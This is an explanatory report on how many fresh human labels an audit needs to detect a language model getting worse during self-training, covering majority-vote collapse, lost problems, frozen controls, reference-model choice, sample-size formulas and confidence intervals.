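# How many fresh human labels are needed to catch a model getting worse during self-training

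## Self-training loops and the terms used to describe an audit

A self-training loop repeatedly trains a machine-learning model on data that the model, or an earlier version of it, generated, labelled or filtered. The idea is decades older than today's language models, and Takahashi (2026) cites work from 1965 onwards. In the classic form Takahashi describes, a model is fitted to some labelled examples, predicts labels for unlabelled ones, and is then trained on those predictions as if they were correct. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for using such loops today. Expert-written data is expensive, and human feedback may carry less information as models approach human ability.

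A model in a self-training loop can get worse while the loop's own scores look healthy. An audit guards against this by having people, often experts, judge a sample of the model's outputs to measure the model, not to train it. Their labels cost money, so it matters how few are enough. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that loops with no outside signal degrade, that no practical system has to run without one, and that nobody has established how little of it is enough. Statistics can determine how many labels an audit needs to detect a decline of a given size, but not how much outside signal a loop needs to improve.

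### One round, step by step

A round is one pass of the loop, and it ends in a new version of the model. Consider a loop that trains on mathematics problems without an answer key:

1. Generate. The current model writes several solutions to each problem, say 32.
2. Filter or score. The loop takes the most frequent final answer as the label (a majority vote) and rewards the solutions that end in it.
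3. Train. An update makes the rewarded solutions more likely.
4. Repeat. The new version writes the solutions for the next round.

If 60% of the model's solutions to one problem end in the same wrong answer, that answer usually wins the vote and becomes the label, so the correct solutions get no reward. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces how the update then makes the wrong answer more frequent, which gives it a larger share of the next vote. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a round of training run to its optimum multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β sets the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. With β = 1, a wrong answer that starts at 60% reaches about 80% after one such round and 92% after two. Real training takes smaller steps, so each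 round produces only part of that increase.

The error begins in step 1, and step 2 is the only step in the loop that could stop it. If the filter lets the error through, step 3 trains the model on it, and the next round's data will contain more of it.

### Three rounds of training on a model's own text

In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Findings of EACL, 2026), Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues ran nearly the simplest form of the loop. They started from the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open language models. Because OLMo-2's pre-training text is public, they could check how well later versions still predicted it.

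In each round, the current model generated one billion tokens (word pieces) by continuing prefixes drawn at random from the original training text. The model then trained on this output, and the new version generated the next billion tokens. The team tested two model sizes with prefixes of 0, 3 or 64 tokens, making six runs of three rounds each. After every round, the team measured performance on six standard benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions) and Natural Questions (factual questions). It also measured perplexity, which is how poorly the model predicted the original text (lower is better).

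| Model and prefix | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no prefix | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 | −1.3 |
| 7B, 3 tokens | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 | −1.5 |
| 7B, 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 | −0.9 |
| 13B, no prefix | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 | −1.7 |
| 13B, 3 tokens | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 | −2.2 |
| 13B, 64 tokens | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 | −1.7 |

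*Average score on the six benchmarks, from Nakamura and colleagues; the last column is simple subtraction.*

The benchmark average fell in every round of every run. The losses varied by benchmark, and the 7B model without a prefix lost 3.0 points on Natural Questions but only 0.4 on MMLU. Perplexity was worse by round 3 in all six runs, rising from 11.04 to about 12 for the 7B model and from 9.61 to a little over 10 for the 13B model. After one round, however, the perplexity of the 13B model without a prefix had improved to 9.32, although its benchmark average had already dropped by 0.8 points.

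The team also tried filtering the text by the 7B model's own perplexity. They had the model generate three times as much text as training required, sorted the passages into three tiers, and trained on only one tier in each run. After one round, the averages were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 for the low, middle and high tiers, compared with 59.5 without a filter and 59.9 at the start. The filter may have prevented some of the loss, but it produced no gain over the starting average.

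In a control run with the same training settings but a billion tokens of real text from OLMo-2's second training stage, the 7B model rose to 60.6 and the 13B model stayed at 65.3. This suggests that the generated text caused the decline, rather than something like an excessive learning rate. The generated text also seems to have deteriorated. GPT-4o, which the team used as a judge, preferred the 7B model's passages (64-token prefix) to the original corpus in 19% of comparisons in round 1 and 13% in round 3.

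The tables give one score per condition with no margin of error, and the differences are small. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, a 2-point gap between two models on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. The regular decline across runs is better evidence than any single score, but the six runs are not independent because they share two starting models and one set of questions. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that collapse is inherent in naive self-training and that successes elsewhere probably come from pipelines to which people have added outside knowledge. The first claim fits their results, at least for models of this size, but the second is an inference because they ran no such pipeline.

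The decline can be slow, which makes an audit hard to plan. One run lost 0.1 points in its first round, and the worst run lost 2.2 points over three rounds.

### Why the loop's own score cannot replace outside labels

The perplexity filter had an obvious weakness because the same model wrote and graded the passages. Chen and colleagues call this general problem a self-confirming loop. When the generator and evaluator share weights, their errors correlate, and the loop tends to reward the model's most confident mistakes.

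When a model trains on its own majority-vote answers, the votes don't show whether the majority is correct. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the model's solutions split 60 to 40. The model is right 60% of the time if the popular answer is correct and 40% of the time if it is wrong, but the votes look the same in both cases, and nothing inside the loop can tell them apart. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this error from random sampling error. Sampling more solutions reduces the random error, but it makes a wrong majority more likely when the model favors the wrong answer. A model that is right 40% of the time produces a wrong majority in about 88% of votes among 33 solutions, and in about 98% of votes among 101. In one run that Wang and colleagues report, agreement approached 100%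 while accuracy fell to zero.

Some evidence on training points the other way. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that, in five models, updates from majority votes pointed in nearly the same direction as updates from correct labels. Errors that are unrelated across problems cancel out over a large batch. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct labels left the update direction intact, but flipping the same share by one shared rule destroyed it. He et al. saw something similar on a small scale. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on one problem at a time, in 22 of 25 cases training only strengthened the answer the model already favoured. Yet training on six problems, where most of the rewarded answers were wrong, changed the model's answers to two unseen problems from wrong to right.

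Training on wrong labels therefore does not always produce a bad model. This supports using votes as a training signal, but it doesn't provide a way to measure accuracy from them. Finding out whether the errors follow a shared rule requires correct labels. Even in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, training on correct labels gave a better final result than training on votes.

Outside labels can also come from a proof checker or a program's test suite, since both are independent of the model. Chen and colleagues rank both above any learned judge. Audits by people matter most where no such checker exists. Yang and colleagues object that human evaluation does not scale with the growth of these systems. This is a fair objection to having people grade everything, but a weaker one to having them grade a sample. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that self-training at first kept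 pace with training on true answers, and proposes that a small validation set with true labels could identify when to stop. How small that set can be depends on sampling statistics.

### What a sample of 100 answers can reveal

An audit tries to estimate population accuracy, the share of correct answers over all the inputs the model has to handle. Nobody can observe this directly, so auditors measure sample accuracy, the share correct among the outputs they labelled. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards institute NIST, makes a related distinction, which the trade outlet Executive Gov summarises as accuracy on a fixed set of questions versus accuracy on the broader population of similar questions. To estimate accuracy on the broader population, an audit needs a fresh sample, meaning inputs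 drawn for that audit that have not influenced training or earlier decisions about the loop.

Suppose the model's population accuracy is 80% and the auditors label 100 answers. They will rarely count exactly 80 correct. The standard error gives the typical distance between sample and population accuracy. For accuracy p and n independent answers it is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (2025) applies the same formula to test sets of 10 to 500 items. If many teams each drew their own 100 answers from this unchanged model, about 97% of them would count between 72 and 88 correct.

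In practice, the auditors have to estimate the population accuracy from one count. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed so that, if the audit were repeated many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the population accuracy. With 80 correct out of 100, the usual approximation extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 80%, from roughly 72% to 88%.

The formula assumes that answers are independent. Five answers to each of 20 questions don't count as 100 independent answers, because a model tends to get all five answers to a hard question wrong. According to *evalci*, standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same question can be more than three times as large as those that assume independence.

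To decide whether the model has got worse, the auditors compare it with a reference model, usually the version from before the loop began or the last one that passed an audit. Assume for the moment that the reference accuracy is known to be exactly 80%. The null hypothesis is that accuracy has not fallen. The auditors fix a rule in advance, such as reporting a drop if 72 or fewer of the 100 answers are correct.

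The false alarm rate is the probability that the rule signals a drop when there is none. Here it is about 3.4%. A threshold of 73 would raise it to 5.6%, so 72 is the highest threshold that keeps it below 5%.

Power is the probability that the rule reports a drop of a stated size when the drop is real. If accuracy has fallen to 75%, this rule catches the drop only about 28% of the time, so a reassuring result would be very weak evidence that accuracy has not fallen that far.

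The minimum detectable drop is the smallest fall that a test can detect with a given power and false alarm rate. For these 100 answers and 80% power, it is roughly 11 points. It describes the audit and its sampling, so it can change while the model stays the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a worked example by Miller in which collecting more responses per question cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%, with the same model and questions.

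### The standard case

This report compares audit designs on one standard case, in which accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and the audit should have a false alarm rate of 5% and power of 80%. That false alarm rate and power are conventional. *MedHELM* (2025), an evaluation of language models on medical tasks, also uses them, and its smallest detectable differences range from 0.008 to 0.087 depending on the benchmark. Its test is two-sided, meaning it looks for a difference in either direction. The standard case uses a one-sided test because the audit only has to catch a fall, so the full 5% false alarm rate can be allotted to that direction.

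An audit with 100 labels misses a five-point fall most of the time, even though a fall that size is more than twice the largest average loss in Nakamura and colleagues' experiment.

Besides buying more labels, the designer of an audit has other choices to make. Average accuracy may be the wrong quantity to measure, because the damage could be in rare inputs that barely affect an average. The designer must also decide whether the old and new versions should answer the same inputs, whether last month's inputs can be reused, and whether the auditors may stop as soon as the results look bad. A loss too small to detect in one round might be detectable over several, if there is a sound way to combine the evidence. The human labels will contain mistakes, and a model acting as judge is cheaper but may share the audited model's errors. Each extra audit uses labels that could have made another one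 larger, so the designer has to decide how many rounds may pass between audits.

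## What counts as degradation

A model can get worse in four ways: its mean accuracy falls, it fails problems it used to solve, it does worse on one group of inputs, or it makes severe errors more often. One round of training can cause some of these without the others. The invented figures below describe a medical question-answering model before and after a round. A question is lost if the model answered it correctly before the round and wrongly afterwards, and gained if the reverse happened.

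| Questions | Number | Correct before | Lost | Gained | Correct after | Dangerous errors, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 900 | 730 | 60 | 130 | 800 | 1 → 1 |
| Drug dosages | 100 | 70 | 40 | 5 | 35 | 1 → 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 100 | 135 | 835 | 2 → 6 |

The new version's average accuracy rose from 80% to 83.5%, but it got wrong 100 of the 800 questions the old version had answered correctly, its accuracy on dosages halved, and its dangerous errors tripled. An auditor who looked only at the average would approve it. Dosage questions make up a tenth of the sample, so a 35-point fall there lowers the average by only 3.5 points, and gains on other questions more than offset it. Detecting a decline on a small group of questions, or a rise in rare severe errors, requires a different sample from the one used to measure an average.

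Whether the lost answers matter depends on how people use the model. A model that loses 100 correct answers and gains 135 has improved if every question matters equally, but Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that knowledge is not interchangeable in this way. A programmer who relied on the model for the syntax of one cloud service is not helped if the model forgets it and learns the rules of another library. When they compared models before and after instruction tuning, the losses were largest on questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics improved.

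*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a lost input a negative flip and reports negative flips as a share of all inputs, which is 10% in the table. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that such losses are common when developers update language-processing models. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), Cho, Chunara and Behrouz report retention, the share of previously correct answers that stay correct, which would be 87.5% here. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on medical exam questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks. Mean accuracy rose by 0.05 points, yet 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. In another experiment, mean accuracy over four tasks fell by 2.0 points, while accuracy on the worst task fell by 9.6. Both experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, so they show how an average can hide losses but not how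 often self-training causes them.

### Choosing the reference model

Whether a model counts as degraded can depend on which earlier version it is compared with. Suppose accuracy, measured without error, starts at 80% and falls by one point in each of ten rounds, and the auditors accept any version that loses no more than two points. If they compare each version with the previous one, all ten pass and the model ends at 70%. If they compare each version with round 0, the model fails in round 3. The worst of Nakamura and colleagues' runs also declined in small steps, none larger than 0.9 points.

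A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an existing one. A slightly inferior treatment can then become the comparison for the next trial, so that efficacy declines from one generation to the next. Medical statisticians call this decline biocreep (Beryl and Vach, 2011, *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*). *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing the permitted margin at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials. In a self-training loop, round 0 can serve as a similar fixed reference.

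Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same problem for diagnostic software. They tracked sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), with a permitted margin of five points on each. Each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two. When each update was tested against the last approved version, both measures fell well below their starting values. Rules that required an update to be acceptable against every earlier approved version limited these declines.

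Testing only against the initial version also has a weakness, because a much-improved model can lose most of its gains and still beat its starting point. The rule that used the initial version did worst for this reason in another simulation, where the proposed models improved for fifteen steps and then alternated between ten-step declines and recoveries. Auditors therefore have reason to compare with both round 0 and the best version accepted since. However, stricter tests also delay good updates. The rule that looked only at the last approved version had less strict tests, and for that reason it gave the best average performance in the same simulation.

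### Losses in a model that never trained

Counting lost problems needs another safeguard, because a model can appear to lose problems without changing. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with a frozen control, a copy of the starting model that receives no further training but goes through the same evaluation as the trained versions. Any problem the frozen control appears to gain or lose is a measurement error.

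The team trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, for three rounds on 256 mathematics problems per round. In one set of runs, the team used STaR, which keeps the model's own solutions when they reach the known correct answer. In another, the team kept the solutions that agreed with the model's majority vote. For comparison, the team also trained the model on correct solutions from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

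Before judging any trained version, the team had the frozen model answer each of 200 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark twice. The sampling temperature was zero, which makes a model pick the most probable next token, so the two passes should have matched. On the second pass, the model failed 9 problems it had solved on the first and solved 6 it had failed. A trained model with the same results would have seemed to get worse, losing three problems for every two it gained.

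Most of this variation came from the server, which processes many requests together. The mix of requests changes how it rounds intermediate results. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last decimal place can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer changes with it. On one geometry problem, the two answers were identical for 1,523 characters, then diverged and ended at 180 and 120 degrees. In a separate test, sending the requests one at a time reduced the number of changed verdicts from 16 in 200 to 4.

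Xu and colleagues therefore sampled 128 answers to each problem and recorded the share that were correct (the solve rate). An unsolved problem counts as solved once its solve rate reaches 59%, and a solved problem counts as lost once its rate falls below 41%. Between those limits, a problem keeps its previous status. The limits lie two standard errors from 50%, since 2√(0.5 × 0.5/128) ≈ 0.088. Under this rule, the frozen model lost one of the 200 problems and gained none.

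### Problems lost while accuracy rose

The team selected 1,163 problems of intermediate difficulty because problems that a model nearly always or nearly never solves rarely switch between solved and unsolved. The untrained model solved 711 of the 1,163.

| Model | Lost | Gained | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 106 | 149 | 55.0% → 60.6% |
| Majority vote | 88 | 145 | 55.0% → 59.0% |
| Frozen control | 8 | 10 | no training |

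*Results after three rounds, from Xu and colleagues. The control figures are medians over many orderings of five evaluations of the untrained model.*

STaR raised mean accuracy by 5.6 points, but in the same run the model lost 15% of the problems it had been able to solve. In twenty comparisons of the frozen model with itself, no problem's solve rate moved by more than 23.4 points. Solve rates fell by more than that on 58 of the 106 problems lost under STaR and 60 of the 88 lost under majority voting.

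One lost problem asks for the number of ones minus the number of zeros in the binary form of 199. The original model solved it in 104 of 128 attempts, and the version trained on majority votes solved it in 8. In the solutions Xu and colleagues print, both versions convert the number correctly, but the trained one counts six ones instead of five. The wrong answer is now the most frequent, so it would win the next vote.

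The team chose problems that could easily switch between solved and unsolved, so the 15% is not a forgetting rate for ordinary inputs. On the 200 MATH-500 problems, STaR and the frozen control each lost one, and majority voting lost two. A test can also be too hard to show losses. The team had predicted more losses where the majority vote was less reliable, and trained on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, where the vote was right only 26% to 30% of the time. The model lost none, but it had solved only 8 of the 60 problems before training.

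Training on the larger model's solutions produced 177 apparent losses, the most of any method. The model had picked up its teacher's long-winded style, and after one round 65% of its answers hit the length limit, up from 16.5%. Accuracy among finished answers rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, although the problems it finished may have been easier. Xu and colleagues excluded these losses from their count of damaged abilities. An audit should still record unfinished answers, separately from wrong ones, because a user may consider half an answer a loss.

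### Repeated runs and small samples

The balance of gains and losses also varied between training runs. The team repeated both self-training methods with new random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training, and compared all runs on the same 175 problems. STaR gained more problems than it lost in all three runs. Majority voting lost 11 and gained 20 in its first run, lost 29 and gained 19 in its second, and lost 24 and gained 18 in its third. Its mean accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. An audit's result still holds for the model version it tested, but a good result for one run is weak evidence about the next run.

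A pilot with 112 problems was also too small, producing only 24 gains and losses. Losses made up 54% of these changes under one method and 42% under the other, and the team calculated that it needed about 249 changes per method to tell whether the difference was real. Only borderline problems produce changes, so Xu and colleagues estimate that counting changes takes about ten times as much data as measuring mean accuracy.

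The team also tested for severe failures by checking whether self-training made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. With 10 prompts, the refusal rate appeared to fall by 10 points. With 50 prompts the effect disappeared, but the larger test was also unreliable. Three repetitions on the same stored versions of the majority-vote model gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and the −11.5 result would have counted as statistically significant on its own. The team could conclude only that any change was smaller than about 11 points.

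### A better vote in a collapsing model

Another set of runs used the majority vote as a reward in reinforcement learning, with AIME as the test. All three runs ended with the model repeating itself until it reached the length limit. In one of them, the majority vote's accuracy on the training problems rose from 77.9% in the first round to 85.1% in the second, and agreement among the model's answers rose from 78% to 86%. Over the same two rounds, the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96%, and test accuracy fell from 29.5% to 9.0%.

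Timing explains part of the contrast, because the second vote came from the model before round two and the test measured the model after it. Even when the team checked that vote against the true answers, they saw no warning. An audit has to evaluate outputs from the finished version.

### What a frozen control measures that a formula misses

Textbook formulas can predict some false gains and losses. Harmon and colleagues use one to correct for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 75%, the losses due to luck come to (0.20/3) × 0.25, or about 1.7%, of the questions under their formula. The formula assumes that a model guesses evenly among the options whenever it does not know the answer, and that guesses before and after training are independent.

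A frozen control needs neither assumption, and it also captures causes of change that nobody thought to model. At temperature zero, a formula for sampling error predicts no changes, but the frozen model's verdict changed on 220 of the 1,163 problems (18.9%). The control has less advantage over a formula when random sampling is the main source of error. With 128 answers per problem, a binomial calculation predicted 3 gains and 4 losses, and the control showed 4 gains and 3 losses.

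The control needs repeating. In one comparison, the untrained model solved 7 of 25 AIME problems at least once after failing all 128 earlier attempts at each. Requiring two correct answers removed all seven in that comparison, but over 110 such comparisons the untrained model met the stricter requirement on 5.8% of the problems it had previously failed. The team needed nine evaluations before the estimate stabilized.

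Xu and colleagues then pooled eleven evaluations into one baseline and tested each problem against it. Each self-training run improved performance on at most 2 of the 22 problems that the untrained model had rarely or never solved, while training on the larger model's solutions improved performance on 8 to 11. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant on the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved in 1,408 attempts.

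All the main findings come from one model family, three rounds of training and mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B had probably seen the 1,163 problems before, so some of the losses may come from training that disturbed its memory of the answers. Software graded the answers by comparing them with a key, which made 128 attempts per problem practical. People would have to judge almost 149,000 answers to do the same grading for one version of the model.

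A human audit usually has one answer per input, which is when false gains and losses are most common. They largely cancel in an average, so they affect it much less than a count of lost problems. The frozen model's 220 changes were 120 losses and 100 gains, which moved its measured accuracy by only 1.7 points. An audit that needs a count of lost problems can include a control by having the reference model answer the same inputs twice and giving both sets to labellers who don't know which is which, but this leaves fewer labels for other inputs.

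## The smallest drop that one audit can detect

A fall in mean accuracy is the easiest decline to plan an audit for, because one formula gives the number of labels needed. Suppose the auditors know the reference model's accuracy is exactly p₀ and want to catch a fall to p₁. They label n answers, each to a different and independent input, and report a drop if the share correct is at or below a threshold c.

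Two requirements fix c and n. For a 5% false alarm rate, c must be 1.645 standard errors below p₀, because a normally distributed result falls further below its mean than that only 5% of the time. For 80% power, c must be 0.842 standard errors above p₁, so that a model that has really fallen to p₁ scores below the threshold 80% of the time. Writing z_a for 1.645 and z_b for 0.842,

c = p₀ − z_a·√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n) and c = p₁ + z_b·√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n).

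Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives

n = [ (z_a·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_b·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]².

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives a formula for comparing two models in the same way. In the standard case, the fraction is (1.645 × 0.4 + 0.842 × 0.433)/0.05 = 20.45, and squaring it gives about 418 labels. The auditors report a drop if fewer than about 76.8% of the answers are correct. Raising the power to 90% would take about 588 labels.

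The same formula, solved for the drop, shows what a fixed budget can detect.

| Labels | Minimum detectable drop from 80% |
|---|---|
| 50 | 15.0 points |
| 100 | 10.5 points |
| 200 | 7.3 points |
| 400 | 5.1 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points |

*One-sided false alarm rate of 5%, power of 80%, baseline known exactly.*

Halving the drop that an audit must detect roughly quadruples the number of labels it needs, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of that number. For a model that starts at 80%, detecting a 10-point drop takes about 109 labels, a 5-point drop 418, a 2.5-point drop 1,630 and a 1-point drop about 10,000. Detecting a 2.2-point drop, the largest average loss in Nakamura and colleagues' experiment, would take about 2,100.

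The number of labels needed also depends on the starting accuracy, because right-or-wrong scores vary most near 50%. Detecting a five-point drop takes about 149 labels when accuracy starts at 95%, but about 614 when it starts at 55%.

### When the baseline is also an estimate

In practice, somebody had to measure the reference model as well. If the auditors draw two independent samples of equal size, one for each version, the errors of both enter the comparison and their variances add:

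n per version ≈ (z_a + z_b)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)² = 6.18 × 0.3475 / 0.0025 ≈ 860.

If the baseline must also be estimated, the audit needs about 1,720 labels in total, roughly four times as many as with a known baseline. If the auditors instead measure the baseline on 418 labels, treat the result as exact, and then label 418 answers from an unchanged model, they will falsely report a drop about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

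Reusing an old baseline can save labels if it is large enough. To detect a five-point drop with 80% power, the new version needs about 750 labels if the reference model already has 1,000. If the reference model has only 300, no number of new labels is enough, because the standard error of the difference must be about 2.0 points and the baseline alone contributes 2.3. Giving both versions the same inputs usually reduces the number of labels needed, as the next section explains.

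### Audits with few labels

The formula relies on the normal approximation, which treats the number of correct answers as continuous and symmetrically distributed. An exact binomial test instead adds up the probabilities of the possible counts. For 50 labels and a baseline of 80%, the approximation puts the threshold at 35 correct answers, but an unchanged model scores 35 or fewer 6.1% of the time, which is above the 5% limit. The exact test therefore uses 34, which gives a false alarm rate of 3.1%. With that threshold, the audit detects a fall to 75% only 16% of the time.

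Because of the same effect, the first section's rule for 100 answers (72 or fewer correct) needs a true drop of slightly more than 11 points, rather than the 10.5 in the table. In the standard case, a common correction for whole numbers raises the required sample size from 418 to about 438.

The usual 95% confidence interval has a related weakness because it takes its standard error from the observed accuracy. If the model happens to do well in the sample, the standard error shrinks. For 48 correct answers out of 50, the interval runs from 90.6% to 101.4%, and for 50 out of 50 it has zero width.

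Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals miss the true accuracy. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

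For a model whose accuracy is exactly 80%, a direct binomial calculation with 100 labels gives a 93.3% chance that the usual interval contains the true accuracy. The whole interval lies above the true accuracy in 4.7% of audits and below it in 2.0%, so an auditor who relies on it will be too favourable to the model more often than too harsh.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson method tries every possible true accuracy and keeps those for which the observed count would be unsurprising, using the standard error that belongs to each candidate. For an observed accuracy p̂ and z = 1.96, its limits are

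[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²)) ] / (1 + z²/n).

For 80 correct out of 100, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 71.1% to 86.7%, and the usual normal-approximation interval runs from 72.2% to 87.8%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which inverts the exact binomial test, runs from 70.8% to 87.3%. It guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reached the same recommendation for single proportions after simulating samples of 15 to 100 items. The paper also advises against bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the observed data, because they were too narrow in almost every case at these sizes. Arawjo's software does not report statistics on fewer than 15 items. That is a minimum for trustworthy calculations, but it doesn't make an audit of 15 labels useful.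 Even with 20 labels, an exact test detects a fall from 80% to 75% only about 10% of the time.

Miller recommends the normal approximation for evaluations with many questions, so Miller and Bowyer and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest. At 418 labels and 80% accuracy, the limits of the two intervals differ by about 0.3 percentage points. The choice of interval matters more when an audit reports results for subgroups of 30 or 50 labels.

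### Related inputs

All these figures assume independent inputs. Several questions about one document are not independent, and neither are repeated answers to one question, so an audit that uses them gives less information than one with the same number of independent inputs.

Survey statisticians use the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, to measure the precision lost when inputs share a source. Here m is the number of inputs per source and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which equals the number of labels when ρ is 0 and falls to the number of sources when ρ is 1.

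*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimates ρ on real evaluations. For a small mathematics model, ρ was about 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic, which fills each of its school mathematics templates with different names and numbers. The pilot estimate was about 0.04 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. If an audit takes five inputs from each source, it would need about 480 labels to match 418 independent ones with the programming value, and about 1,660 with the mathematics value. Auditors cannot guess ρ from the design alone, so they need earlier results or a pilot.

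Qiu also drew repeated samples of 100 mathematics problems. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. Intervals that assumed independence stayed about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%. On the programming tasks, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as precise an estimate as 26 tasks chosen at random.

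Clustered standard errors correct for this by adding the correlations within each group to the variance. Miller applied them to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. That is about a ninefold increase in variance, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%.

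The correction is reliable only with enough groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. When Qiu used a similar method, resampling whole sources, only 85% of the 95% intervals contained the true score with 10 templates. With one repository, none did, because differences between sources can't be estimated from a single source. Widening the ordinary interval with a value of ρ from a pilot restored coverage to 93% to 98% on the concentrated samples. Taking one input from each source is simpler, though, when there are enough sources.

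### Random answers to the same input

Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts. One comes from which questions the auditors drew, and the other from the randomness of the answers. Averaging K answers per question divides the second part by K but leaves the first unchanged.

In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance between answers to the same question is 1/6. Averaging two answers per question cuts the total variance by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. The reduction can't exceed two-thirds, however many answers are averaged.

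This helps when software does the grading. When people do, each extra answer costs a label that could have gone to a new question. In the same example, four answers to each of 100 questions give twice the variance of one answer to each of 400 questions. The worked example in the first section, where the smallest detectable difference fell from 13.2% to 7.5%, used 198 questions and raised K from 1 to 10 for both models. A human audit would have to judge 3,960 answers instead of 396. Spending those labels on 1,980 questions answered once by each model would bring the figure down to about 4.2%. (Miller's variance for the difference between the models is 1/9, where the stated assumptions give 1/12. Correcting it changes the three figures to 12.9%, 6.8% and 4.1%.)

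The sample-size formula needs no adjustment for random decoding when each input gets one answer, because a right-or-wrong score with a mean of 80% has a variance of 0.16 whether the variation comes from the questions or the answers. Lowering the sampling temperature does not help. Miller shows that it can move variance from the answers to the questions, where repeated sampling cannot reduce it, and that it can change the accuracy itself. An audit should use the settings that the model's users will have.

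### Sample sizes in published human evaluations

Researchers have rarely collected enough human judgements to detect small differences. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined 117 rating-scale comparisons from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a major conference on language processing. People rated 100 items or fewer in 69% of the comparisons, and more than 200 in only 18%. The most common design had three ratings per item.

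The team then simulated experiments, using the variation between raters and items in several large datasets. With three raters and 100 items, a typical study had adequate power only for differences of 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with unusually consistent data, detecting a difference of 0.05 on 100 items took ten or more ratings per item.

Card and colleagues also warn that a significant result from a small sample tends to exaggerate the true difference. The 100-label audit, for example, detects a drop only at 72 correct answers or fewer, so every alarm shows a fall of at least eight points, even if the true fall is five. Auditors who see an alarm from a small sample should be more confident that the model got worse than in the measured size of the drop.

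Later work on summaries of news articles found similar problems. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) reports that recent human evaluations typically used 50 to 100 examples. For pairs of systems one to two points apart on an automatic measure of word overlap, 100 examples gave a power of about 20% and 500 gave about 50%. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, from the same year, includes an item in its checklist for human evaluation that can be met with either an effect-size estimate or a power analysis.

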